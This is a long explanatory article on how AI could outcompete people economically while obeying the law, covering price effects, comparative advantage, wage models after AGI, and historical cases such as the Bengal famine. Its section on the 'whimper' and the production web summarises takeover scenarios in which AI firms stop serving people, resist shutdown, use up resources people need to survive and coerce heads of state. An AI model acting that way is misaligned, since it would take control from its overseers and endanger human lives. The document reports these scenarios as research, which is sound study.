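# Economic outcompetition of people by AI that trades fairly and obeys the law

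## What would it mean for AI to outcompete people without breaking any rules?

AI would outcompete people without breaking any rules if it took over most of the market through lawful trade alone. AI systems, or the companies that run them, would keep their contracts, respect other people's property and safety, and use no force, threats or fraud. Buyers would choose them because their goods and services were cheaper or better. If this went far enough, human labour and human-run firms could matter very little to the economy. Writers on AI safety have discussed versions of the idea since about 2016, mostly as an alternative to the better-known scenario in which an AI system suddenly seizes control.

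AI could outcompete people through a series of ordinary steps. Suppose a bookkeeping firm with eight staff charges a local shop $400 a month. An AI-run firm (a business in which AI makes most of the decisions and does most of the work, whoever legally owns it) offers the same service for $60. The shop switches, and so do its neighbours. The bookkeepers' bank judges the AI-run firm a better borrower and lends to it instead. The bookkeepers accept pay cuts, then their firm closes, and they look for work in a town where other offices are closing too. They cut their spending, often at businesses that also employ people. When the lease on their old office runs out, a data-centre company outbids everyone else for the building and its power connection.

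The shop saves $340 a month. The bookkeepers have lost their customers' spending, which they never owned, but nobody has touched them or their property. Economists call this kind of loss a pecuniary externality, or price effect, meaning a gain or loss that reaches someone only through changed prices or demand.

Being outcompeted in this sense means losing customers, jobs or investment because others freely choose a rival. This happens to businesses every day, and courts do not normally compensate for it. Competition from AI would be broader. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people free to move into more complex work. AI may compete with people in nearly all cognitive work at once, including the jobs that a displaced bookkeeper would move to.

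### What the rules forbid and what they allow

A rule-abiding AI does not steal, threaten, defraud or break contracts. It may undercut a rival until the rival closes, bargain hard, outbid people for land and energy, and refuse to trade. For example, a power supplier that follows these rules may decline to renew an expired contract, but it may not threaten to sabotage the customer's generator unless the customer pays more.

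Outbidding people could do the most damage of the moves the rules permit. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that produces more every year while AI systems compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, until many people cannot afford even necessities. A family could become unable to pay for heating in this way without anyone stealing from it.

The definition is less clear in borderline cases. Competition law in many countries forbids some kinds of below-cost pricing, so a rule-abiding AI would avoid them. But open lobbying is legal in most places, so an AI-run firm could obey a law that it had helped to write.

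In any real economy, some AI would break the rules, but the case where none does is worth studying because some people rest their hopes on it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, lists law among the reasons writers give for expecting people to do well alongside far more capable AI. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, holds that a law all parties accept matters most, and that people could then live on retirement income from what they own. If people could lose badly even when AI obeys the law, then law alone is not enough to support that hope.

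A selfish AI might also prefer trade for economic reasons, so lawful conduct does not have to come from goodwill. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers an acquisitive AI that is far more capable than people and has no long-term stake in them. Because people can withhold what they have not yet produced, the AI has a reason to trade on credit instead of stealing. Thompson's other cases involve a tempered form of predation, so they are not rule-abiding in the sense used here, and human welfare gets progressively worse across the analysis.

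### The vocabulary of gains and losses

Economists and bargaining theorists have standard terms for who gains from a trade and how much. In the table's example, the shop would have paid the bookkeeper up to $500 a month, because that is what the next bookkeeper in town charges, and the bookkeeper would have accepted anything above $300.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary exchange | A trade that each party is free to refuse and accepts because it prefers the trade to refusing | The shop buys a month of bookkeeping for $400 |
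| Surplus | The total gain a trade creates, to be divided between its parties | $200: the gap between the shop's $500 and the bookkeeper's $300 |
| Disagreement point (also outside option, or BATNA) | What each party ends up with if they reach no deal | The shop once had to pay $500 elsewhere; now it pays $60 |
| No-interaction baseline | How well off a party would be if the other party did not exist | The bookkeeper's $400 a month in a town with no AI-run firm |
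| Bargaining power | The ability to obtain good terms, which depends on both sides' disagreement points and on skill, patience and information | With a $60 rival in town, the bookkeeper cannot hold out for $400 |
| Comparative advantage | Being able to make something at a lower cost in other goods forgone, even if worse at making everything | The AI is better at both accounts and client visits, but gives up more accounts per visit than a person does |
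| Labour share | The fraction of national income paid for human work | Most of the $400 went on wages; almost none of the $60 does |
| Market selection | The process by which firms or investors that retain and reinvest more come to hold more of the market | A firm that reinvests all its profit outgrows one whose owner lives on the profit |
| Boundary | In the AI researcher Andrew Critch's sense, the layer that approximately separates the inside of a living system from its environment | A cell's membrane, or a person's skin |

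Mohseni bases an argument on the difference between the disagreement point and the no-interaction baseline, which are easy to confuse. Bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if the talks failed. If a bookkeeper asks the AI-run firm for a part-time job and the talks fail, she is left with whatever else the town still offers, which may be much less than she earned before the firm arrived.

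### Who owns the AI?

The scenario has two versions, which raise different problems. In one, people own AI systems, as they do today. In the other, AI systems own assets and sign contracts in their own name.

Where people own the AI, the winners are other people: shareholders, the shop and the shop's customers. Mohseni makes the same point in terms of bargaining. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, people are bargaining with whoever controls it. The dispute is then an old one about distribution among people, and societies can use taxes, pensions and share ownership to settle it. It could still be severe, since a few owners could end up with nearly everything. Owners as a group may not gain, however. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competing firms that replace workers who are also customers. The lost spending falls partly on other firms, so each firm automates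 more than is good for all of them. In the model, workers and owners both lose, even though the firms foresee this.

If AI systems own themselves, their profits need not go to any person. An AI could spend its earnings on computing, energy and land for its own purposes. Mohseni cites the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who nonetheless favour giving AI systems property rights, arguing that this would make repeated, mutually profitable trade between people and AI possible. They exclude the most capable systems from their argument because these may need nothing from people.

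People can also own a company without controlling it in practice. *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem for people choosing careers, describes a scenario in which a company's board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The shareholders still own the company and collect the dividends, but they no longer control its direction. In terms of income, this case counts as human ownership, but in terms of control it looks much more like AI that owns itself.

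### Income, bargaining power and political influence

In this scenario, people can lose income, bargaining power and political influence. Each loss can happen without the others, so anyone who claims that one leads to another has to explain how.

People's incomes can fall even when they stay employed. In one simulation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI firms enter the market, expand output and push down its price, which lowers human wages. But all fourteen human workers keep their jobs. Buyers still depend on what they do, so workers in that position could do some damage by stopping work.

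Bargaining power can disappear while income stays steady or rises. An employee who leaves with a severance package large enough to retire on may be richer than before but no longer has anything the employer needs. Richard Ngo's *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) makes this distinction on a larger scale. Ngo defines autonomy roughly as the ability to "survive and pursue your plans even when others behave adversarially". His example is free trade, which brought the United States economic benefits but left even its military supply chains dependent on Chinese production. Ngo argues that economists tend to ask what is rational at the margin, whereas political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. An allowance that someone else can cut off is worth less by that test than an equal wage for work that someone else needs.

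Political influence is distinct from bargaining power, since a pensioner with no employer to bargain with can still vote, while a well-paid foreign resident with plenty of bargaining power may have no vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the two are connected over time, because states have served their citizens partly out of need for their taxes and labour. This is a claim about history and institutions, and it does not follow from the economics. They call the combined result disempowerment, meaning that people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They also allow for a milder, relative form, in which people stay wealthy but their share of economic influence shrinks.

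Some losses fit under none of these headings. In the experiment *Creative destruction* (2026), AI-made games outperformed human-made ones even when buyers knew which was which. The human designers had enjoyed their work and taken pride in it, and GDP does not include that enjoyment or pride.

### From the "whimper" to the production web

In 2016, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described an early version of this scenario, the "ascended economy", in which a self-contained network of companies operates without people and gradually comes to disregard human values. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put a similar drift at the centre of AI risk. He argued that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported satisfaction, and does much less for goals that are hard to measure, such as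 actually helping someone live well. In his scenario, people get richer for a while, but human reasoning then gradually loses its influence over where society goes, and civilisation ends up "going out with a whimper". However, the corporations he describes eventually turn to manipulation, extortion and theft, so this is not a case of AI obeying the rules. Christiano mentions only briefly, near the end, that influence-seeking systems might "operate legally".

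In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) told a story that stays within the rules for much longer. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that analyses a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their work. Firms that hold back from using it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated firms also negotiate fastest, and they form a small economy covering materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls these companies the production web, and they can run without input from any company outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave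 with very generous retirement packages.

Customers everywhere have plenty of cheap goods. Regulators cannot work out how the companies produce so much, and board members cannot tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Nobody can make a legal case for harm, because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare and consumers are doing very well.

Up to this point, the production web is close to a pure case of rule-abiding outcompetition. Then the companies stop needing to please people, who find the facilities too well defended to shut down, and farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen run out until people can no longer survive. A company can lawfully buy farmland, but using up the air that other people breathe fails to respect their persons, so the ending is no longer a case of outcompetition within the rules. A faster variant in the same post breaks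 the rules sooner, when lethal drones are sent to some heads of state to pressure them into giving up their nuclear weapons.

Critch deliberately varied the details. In different versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers, banks automate instead of falling behind, or countries with loose regulation boom until stricter ones relax their rules. The result is the same each time because competitive pressure to produce drives it, regardless of which company takes which step. Replacing one firm's AI with a better-behaved system would therefore change little.

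The story's weak point is that it is not obvious why companies that grew by satisfying customers would stop doing so. Critch and Russell (2023) retold the story in *TASRA* and gave a four-step explanation. First, AI spreads while it benefits its users. Competition then pushes firms to automate and to prefer dealing with other automated firms, because those deals close faster. People fail to agree on when to slow down. Finally, the automated firms buy from and sell to one another, so neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect human well-being. This explanation works only if human customers and human owners have both ceased to matter. As long as people hold shares in these firms and can exercise their rights as shareholders, someone still has a reason to object.

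Critch later gave human consent a larger role. Critch's 2024 essay *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* describes a gradual process of "industrial dehumanization" that is "effectively consensual" for at least a small fraction of people. Critch expects 1% to 10% of humanity to tolerate it willingly and gain power as it unfolds, and puts the chance of extinction by this route at 50%, on top of 35% for an early loss of control over AI. The extinction figures are one researcher's personal forecast, and lawful competition could have a much less severe outcome.

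In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues extended the idea from the economy to culture and the state, and argued that people could lose control of all three without any AI system planning it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of this kind, particularly their shared assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power bit by bit.

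## How can trades that every party accepts leave someone worse off?

A trade needs the consent of only its buyer and seller, so a rival seller cannot block it, even if she depends on the sale for her living. A series of voluntary trades can therefore ruin someone who took part in none of them.

Suppose a self-employed tax preparer has 100 clients who each pay her $300 a year. An AI firm offers the same service for $30, and 90 of the clients switch to it. The preparer's income falls from $30,000 to $3,000. The 90 clients save $270 each, or $24,300 in total, and the AI firm takes in $2,700. Together these equal the $27,000 the preparer lost, so up to this point money has only moved from her to the clients and the firm.

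The net gain to society is the value of the preparer's freed time minus the cost of running the AI. If each return took her three hours and her time is worth $20 an hour in its next-best use, she gets back 270 hours, worth $5,400. If the AI costs $5 per return to run, its computing costs $450.

| | Change in money | Change after counting her time and the AI's running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tax preparer | −$27,000 | −$21,600 |
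| 90 clients | +$24,300 | +$24,300 |
| AI firm | +$2,700 | +$2,250 |
| Total | $0 | +$4,950 |

The preparer could cut her price to $30 and keep all 100 clients. She would earn $3,000, the same as she gets from ten loyal clients at $300, but she would work 300 hours instead of 30.

### Why losing customers differs from pollution

Economists distinguish the preparer's loss from pollution damage. In an example from the column *Which is a sign of the market working*, pollution falls on a winery's grapes, so the winemaker gets less wine from the same inputs. When a Burger King opens in town, by contrast, the local McDonald's earns less but can still make as many burgers as before. Similarly, the tax preparer can still complete 100 returns a year, but fewer people want to buy them.

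Polluters and the people they harm can also often make a deal. Finance & Development, the International Monetary Fund's magazine, describes a landlord who pays a polluter to pollute less. Both gain if the payment is less than the extra rent the landlord can charge and more than the profit the polluter gives up. The tax preparer can't make such a deal with her client. Keeping the client is worth $240 to her, which is the $300 fee less $60 for three hours of her time. The client saves $270 by leaving, so she can't offer enough to make the client stay.

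The blog post *externalities primer* (2012) reaches the usual policy conclusion that price effects do not misallocate resources and that, if their fairness is a concern, the best remedy is generally to give money to poor people. This defence of price effects depends on how well the system for distributing that money works.

The efficiency claim also requires competitive markets for everything that matters, including insurance, and a tax preparer normally cannot insure herself against her whole profession becoming obsolete. Where such markets are missing, price effects can waste resources as well as redistribute them. This happens in Falk and Tsoukalas's model, where both owners and workers lose.

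### What an efficient market leaves out

The main theoretical argument for leaving price effects alone is the first welfare theorem. It shows that under certain conditions, including full competition and no pollution or similar spillovers, a market outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning no one could gain without someone else losing. Textbooks define market failure by the same standard. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, for example, applies the term to outcomes that are not Pareto efficient.

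The theorem does not compare people's lives before and after a change, and it does not guarantee anyone a minimum income. If the preparer had no other use for her time, she would do better to undercut the AI firm than to sit idle, and competition could push the price down to the AI's running cost of $5. She would then earn about $1.70 an hour, and the outcome could still be efficient, because raising her income would cost somebody else money.

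The winners in the tax example could afford to compensate the preparer. If each departing client paid her $240 out of the $270 saved, she would be as well off as before, each client would keep $30, and the AI firm would keep its profit. The change therefore passes what economists call the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. But each client does better by keeping the whole $270, and the preparer has no legal claim to a share, so compensation on this scale would normally need a tax or some other public scheme.

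If nobody pays, the loss can in principle be fatal. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, point out that the standard theory avoids this problem by assuming that everyone could survive without trading, so that trade could only improve on survival. But hardly anyone today could live for long on what they produce alone. A tax preparer, for example, produces no food. Coles and Hammond drop the assumption and prove that, with modest technical changes, the market outcome is still efficient even when some people starve.

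The main example is a farming economy in which each person needs one sack of grain a year. Growing a sack takes one acre and half a year's work. For every 100 people there are 150 acres, divided equally among 50 owners, while the other 50 people own nothing. The land can grow 150 sacks, which is more than enough for everyone, but farming it takes only 75 full-time workers. Competition for those jobs pushes the wage down to one sack a year, the least a worker can live on. The landowners end up with two and a half sacks each from wages and rent, 25 landless workers get one sack each, and the remaining 25 people starve. This outcome is Pareto efficient, since feeding them would mean taking grain from someone else.

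Coles and Hammond find that redistributing land or income could save everyone in this economy whenever there is enough food for everyone, but subsidising food would not save anyone else. In the example above, the land needs only 75 workers however cheap grain becomes.

### The Bengal famine of 1943

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that something similar had happened in Bengal, then a province of British India. The official inquiry estimated about 1.5 million deaths, but Sen calculated that the inquiry's own method implied about three million.

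Sen's approach starts from what people can legally obtain. A person has an endowment, such as land or the ability to work, and Sen calls the bundles of goods they can exchange it for their exchange entitlement. If none of these bundles contains enough food, the person starves unless someone gives them some. For people who live by selling one thing, the food they can get equals the amount they sell, multiplied by its price and divided by the price of food. A barber can therefore go hungry even if no one takes anything he owns, because people want fewer haircuts, haircuts get cheaper or food gets more expensive.

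Farm records from the Bolpur area show how quickly labourers' wages lost buying power. In December 1941 a day's wage for an unskilled man bought about five pounds of rice. By May 1943 wages had risen by 35%, but rice cost more than five times as much, so a day's wage bought little more than one pound. The amount of rice a barber could buy with the price of a haircut fell by more than four-fifths.

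People who had to buy their food suffered most. In five villages in Faridpur district, 52% of agricultural labourers' families became destitute, compared with 18% of the families of peasant cultivators and share-croppers. Fishermen, transport workers and craftsmen across rural Bengal also suffered badly. Many share-croppers owned no more land than the labourers did, but they were paid a share of the rice crop, so a higher price for rice did not shrink their pay.

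Sen attributed the price rise largely to wartime spending, which the government financed in part by printing money. Soldiers, construction workers and employees in war industries had more to spend, and subsidised food schemes protected more than a million workers in Calcutta and their dependants. Rural labourers had to compete with these buyers for rice, but their wages rose far more slowly than its price. Hoarding and speculation then pushed prices higher. As hungry families cut back on fish, milk and haircuts, the people who sold those things also lost income.

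Most of this was legal. People died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state was guarding. In Sen's account, they went without food because they had no legal claim to it, and nobody had violated any claim they did have. Sen wrote that "starvation deaths can reflect legality with a vengeance." His account describes how property rules worked in Bengal. Whether those rules were just, and whether such losses wrong the people who suffer them, are separate moral questions.

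Historians still dispute how much food there was. Sen estimated that the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. In a 2011 exchange of letters in *The New York Review of Books*, the historian Mark Tauger objected that these figures came mainly from crop forecasts and missed a catastrophic outbreak of brown spot, a fungal disease of rice. Sen replied that he had used the official inquiry's corrected estimates, and that the plant scientists Tauger cited had no harvest totals for Bengal as a whole.

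Ó Gráda (2010), in *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency*, concludes that Bengal had a real food shortfall, though its size can't be established. The government's searches should have found any large stocks that merchants were hiding, but they turned up very little. Prices also stayed fairly high in early 1944, when hoarders would have been selling. Ó Gráda blames wartime priorities above all. Bengal could have coped with the shortfall in peacetime, but the war cabinet in London refused to divert enough ships to bring in grain.

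Even so, Ó Gráda's evidence supports part of Sen's argument. The harvest fell most sharply in western Bengal, but nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths occurred in the east, which normally depended on rice from elsewhere. The size of the local harvest failure does not explain who died, so Sen's point about purchasing power holds even with a sizeable shortage. His stronger claim, that other people's rising incomes could cause a famine with almost no fall in supply, is much less certain.

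The Bengal famine resembles the AI scenario in that people with only their labour to sell lost access to a necessity when others could pay more for it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose access to land and energy in the same way if AI systems can outbid them. But Bengal was far from a free market. Officials removed boats that fishermen and traders relied on, to hinder a Japanese invasion, and provincial governments restricted grain shipments. Demand for farm work did not disappear either, and in 1943 workers brought in the largest rice crop in Bengal's history. Labourers starved because rice became too expensive, whereas AI could both lower demand for people's work and raise the price of some things they need. It could also make many other goods cheaper, which would offset some of the harm.

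### The hand-loom weavers

The way England's hand-loom weavers lost their livelihoods is closer to the tax preparer's case. Many worked at home or in small workshops. Factories with power looms could make cloth more cheaply, and customers bought the cheaper cloth. The weavers kept their looms and their skill, but both were worth less each year.

According to the Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a brief from a research centre at MIT, power looms spread through Britain between 1800 and 1820 and hand-loom weavers' wages collapsed. The British economy boomed, but average real wages stayed largely flat. The collapse changed the mind of David Ricardo, a leading economist of the time, who had believed that machines would necessarily benefit workers.

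The weavers could have limited their losses by moving to equally good jobs, but few were available. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe a steep fall in the weavers' real wages and note that the power-loom factories paid less and were dangerous to work in. Wages across the economy eventually rose with productivity, but Acemoglu and Johnson quote the economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, who report that by many estimates this took longer than an average working lifetime. A weaver who lost his trade in his thirties would probably have stopped working before the gains arrived, though his grandchildren may well have been better off because of the power loom.

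The weavers did not trade in an entirely free market, because Parliament banned workers from combining to bargain for better wages until 1824. Their case also does not show that an AI transition would end as well as the Industrial Revolution eventually did. Power looms needed people to run them, and growing industries needed clerks, mechanics and railway workers, so employers came to compete for labour again. Draught horses also lost their work to machines, but no new work on a similar scale replaced it. If AI can do the new jobs as well as the old ones, wages might not recover even in the long run.

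## Does comparative advantage guarantee people a living wage?

Comparative advantage guarantees that people can still trade profitably with AI that does every job better than they do, but not that their earnings will cover rent and food. David Ricardo developed the principle to explain why a country that is worse at making everything still gains from trade, and many writers now apply his reasoning to people and AI.

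The table describes an imaginary bookkeeping firm whose AI meets clients by video. One AI server is 30 times as fast as a bookkeeper at accounts and six times as fast at client visits.

| | Sets of accounts per hour | Client visits per hour | Accounts given up per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI server | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| One bookkeeper | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The firm has 20 servers and 60 bookkeepers, and its clients want 60 visits an hour. If ten servers handle the visits, the other ten complete 600 sets of accounts and the bookkeepers complete another 120. If the bookkeepers handle the visits, all 20 servers work on accounts and complete 1,200. The firm therefore gains by employing people to do work that its servers do faster.

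When a bookkeeper spends an hour on visits, she frees ten minutes of server time, enough for ten sets of accounts. If customers pay $3 a set, her hour is worth up to $30 to the firm. Working alone, she could complete two sets in that time and earn $6, so her hourly wage will settle between $6 and $30. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* explains that the argument works because people are short of time, while AI is short of compute, the computing power it runs on.

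### How cheap compute lowers the wage

The bookkeeper can earn up to $30 only while servers are scarce. If firms can rent as many extra servers as they like for $3 an hour each, competition will push the price of a set of accounts down to $0.05, the cost of producing one on a server. Ten minutes of server time will then cost $0.50. Since a server can do an hour's worth of the bookkeeper's visits in that time, a firm will not pay the bookkeeper more than $0.50 for them.

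Every number in the table is the same as before. The bookkeeper still has a comparative advantage in visits, and she is right to stick to them, since accounts would earn her only $0.10 an hour. But the most she can earn has fallen from $30 an hour to $0.50. *Why I'm worried about job loss* (2026) makes the general point that wages can collapse, and most of the gains can go to owners of capital, even when people have a comparative advantage. A client who insisted on meeting a human could raise her pay, but would have to pay extra for it.

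How much she suffers depends on what she needs to buy. Her hourly wage of $0.50 still buys ten sets of accounts, as $30 did before. If AI had cut the price of everything else by the same factor, she would be no worse off. But she now earns $4 for eight hours of work, so if her rent is still $30 a day, she cannot pay it.

### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out where wages end up under two main assumptions. The first is that developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this model means knowing how to do every kind of paid work with some finite amount of compute. The second is that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

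Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as energy production, food, logistics and science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests it may include crafts, hospitality, design and the work of academic economists.

In the model, AI eventually enters all bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If AI ran every power station and people made every delivery, electricity output could keep growing, but deliveries would soon limit the rest of the economy because the number of people is fixed. Firms would then use AI for deliveries too. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle. In his example with two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise, and a large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price. Similarly, in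 the bookkeeping example, once clients want more visits than the bookkeepers can handle, servers take the extra visits and the cost of server time sets the price of all visits.

Once AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work, human work simply adds to what compute can do. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, Restrepo's formula is:

Output = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the total amount of compute, H is the amount of compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker whose job would take c units of compute earns A × c, the output of the compute that hiring her frees for other uses. Someone in supplementary work that AI has not taken over earns less than the cost of replacing her, because if she earned more, her employer would save money by automating her job.

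Workers' share of income in this case is H ÷ (Q + H). Workers get half if people and computers can do equal amounts of work, and 1% if computers can do 99 times as much, even if no one's wage has fallen. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, that the world's computers together manage about 10²¹, and that they could one day reach 10⁵⁴. On those figures, today's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so workers' share would not approach zero for a long time. At 10⁵⁴, eight billion people would earn less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income.

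Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Some workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. In a competitive economy, workers earn what they add to output, so if they would produce more in the zone than they earn outside it, moving there would raise total output, and they would already have moved. People as a group therefore earn at least as much as they would without AI, although individual workers can lose.

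This proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land or minerals, people in the AI-free zone must pay the same price for them as everybody else, and AI may have driven that price up. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI could help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that wages and income from land, combined, would still rise. That would not help a tenant who owns no land, like the landless workers in Coles and Hammond's farming economy.

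How fast wages change depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, firms automate gradually and total wages rise as they do. If the limit is finding the right algorithms, one discovery can automate a whole type of work at once. Workers with one task left that AI hasn't learned may earn a large premium for a while, until AI learns it and their pay drops suddenly to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

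### Starting from today's wages

*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a published response to Restrepo's chapter, calls the benefit to workers "much less assured". One reason is that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, but today's economy is already partly automated. Wages could rise in the early stages of automation and then fall in the later ones.

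This happens in several simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). The simulations rank tasks by how complex they are to automate and steadily raise the limit of what machines can do. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the remaining tasks, while investment raises wages by giving each worker more machines to work with. The outcome depends on which effect is faster and on whether any tasks remain that only people can do.

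| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, with a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then recover from about year nine |

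In the two AGI scenarios, output ends up growing by 18% a year, but with the parameters Korinek and Suh chose, the final wage is about 64% below the starting one. People in their model would earn the same wage if they had no machines, so the fall is consistent with Restrepo's result because wages do not drop below that level. Wages fall below today's level because workers are now scarce compared with the machines they use, and full automation ends that scarcity. Workers could not avoid the lower wage by taking today's machines into an AI-free zone, because renting a machine would cost about three times as much as before.

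Wages can collapse well before AI can do everything. Once machines can do enough of the tasks, there are too many people for the rest, so some have to compete directly with machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that, as full automation approaches, labour income survives only if technology makes the remaining human work productive enough or if investment grows fast enough.

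Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would receive what their work is worth, because the owners of AI might gain enough political power to change how income is divided. Their other main objection is that compute may not keep growing so quickly. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although the specialised chips used for AI kept improving for longer. If compute stays expensive, people could remain cheaper than AI for decades in jobs that AI can do.

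### Land, energy and wages below subsistence

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that AGI could push wages below what a person needs to survive. In his model, summarised in *What about the horses* (Tabarrok, 2025), AI workers can replace human workers in any job, so adding billions of them is like adding billions of people to the workforce. Wages fall at first because there are too few machines and buildings for all the workers. Investment can correct that shortage in time, but it cannot create more good sites for factories, so wages may stay low if those sites are limited.

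The Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard economic formula, gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Suppose landowners receive 10% of all income and capital grows as fast as the workforce.

| Growth in the workforce, including AI | Goods an hour's wage buys | Land an hour's wage can rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 79% of the old amount | 10% of the old amount |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 0.1% |
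| 1,000,000 times | 25% | 0.0001% |

The fall in the middle column is modest, and better technology could reverse it. Doubling productivity would offset a thousandfold increase in the workforce. Barnett accepts that innovation could raise wages this way for a time, but expects it to reach limits eventually.

Better technology does not change the last column, because in this formula it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. A worker who needs a fixed amount of land for housing and food could therefore go hungry even if AI-made goods were cheap and plentiful. Inventions that increase the food grown per acre would help by reducing the land each person needs. The same problem would arise with energy if its supply could not expand. Barnett's conclusion is only about wages, and he expects that people could still live comfortably on investments, welfare payments or charity.

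Barnett and Restrepo reach different results because they make different assumptions about resources other than compute and labour. If AI can expand or replace every other resource, more compute does not make human work less productive, and Restrepo's floor under wages holds. If people and AI both need something that is in fixed supply, AI can bid up its price until people's wages no longer cover it.

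A formal model by Korinek and Suh supports Barnett's side. In their business-as-usual scenario, wages rise forever. But when they add a fixed resource that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce relative to capital, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do. The fixed resource lowers the return on extra investment, so automation eventually outpaces investment.

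The real world is probably somewhere in between. Land is fixed, but people can build upwards, and data centres can go in places where few people want to live. Energy supply can grow, though power stations take years to build. Wages could therefore fall below a living wage during rapid AI growth, even if energy became plentiful later.

### Could limited compute protect wages?

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), makes the best-known case for optimism. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that there will never be enough compute to use it for everything. In one of his examples, a unit of compute can provide $1,000 worth of care in a medical appointment or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor provides only $200 worth of care in the same appointment. It still makes sense to leave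 the appointment to the doctor, because using AI for it would mean giving up $2,000 worth of engineering.

Many readers objected that compute will become very cheap. Smith replies that a richer society will also find more valuable uses for it, so the cost of diverting AI to any particular job will rise "without limit". On this view, a doctor's pay could rise for as long as the economy grows.

Restrepo's model supports only part of this reply. The value of a unit of compute never falls to zero, so people's work never becomes worthless. But as compute grows, it fills its best uses, and the value of one more unit settles at a constant. The doctor's pay is therefore capped while the economy keeps growing.

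Smith also makes an exception for resources that people and AI both need. People don't need computer chips to live, so a shortage of chips protects workers. But AI's owners could outbid people for energy and land, which Kulveit and colleagues also fear. Smith compares this with farming along the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. When he republished the essay in 2026, he clarified that this is the real economic danger and called for some limit on data centres' use of land and energy. He thinks limits may prove unnecessary, mainly because chip factories keep getting more expensive, which could hold back compute before energy runs short.

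Smith's argument is therefore compatible with Barnett's. Smith and Barnett both expect that competition for compute alone would not threaten wages, but that people would be in trouble if AI could outbid them for what they need to live.

### Why horses lost their jobs

Horses also had a comparative advantage in something, but it did not keep them employed. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960. Smith argues that the number fell because horses needed urban land for stables and people's time for care, and owners found more profitable uses for the land and the time.

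Tabarrok gives three reasons why people should fare better than horses did. First, engines beat horses by about the same margin at every job, whereas AI's lead over people varies a great deal between jobs, which leaves people with something to specialise in. Second, people can use new machines, which horses could not. Third, horses owned nothing and bought nothing, but people own AI and will spend some of what it earns on things that other people make, such as restaurant meals and handmade goods.

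In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht also thinks the comparison depends too heavily on assuming that AI can fully replace human labour. If it can and it costs less, the conclusion follows immediately, so the argument should be about whether it can.

But the bookkeeper's wage collapsed even though the AI was not a perfect substitute for her. The AI outperformed her 30-fold at accounts but only sixfold at visits, so visits paid her five times as much as accounts would have. That was still only $0.50 rather than $0.10. Tabarrok recognises a version of this problem: people may produce more with AI's help and still earn less if the price of what they produce falls faster than their output rises.

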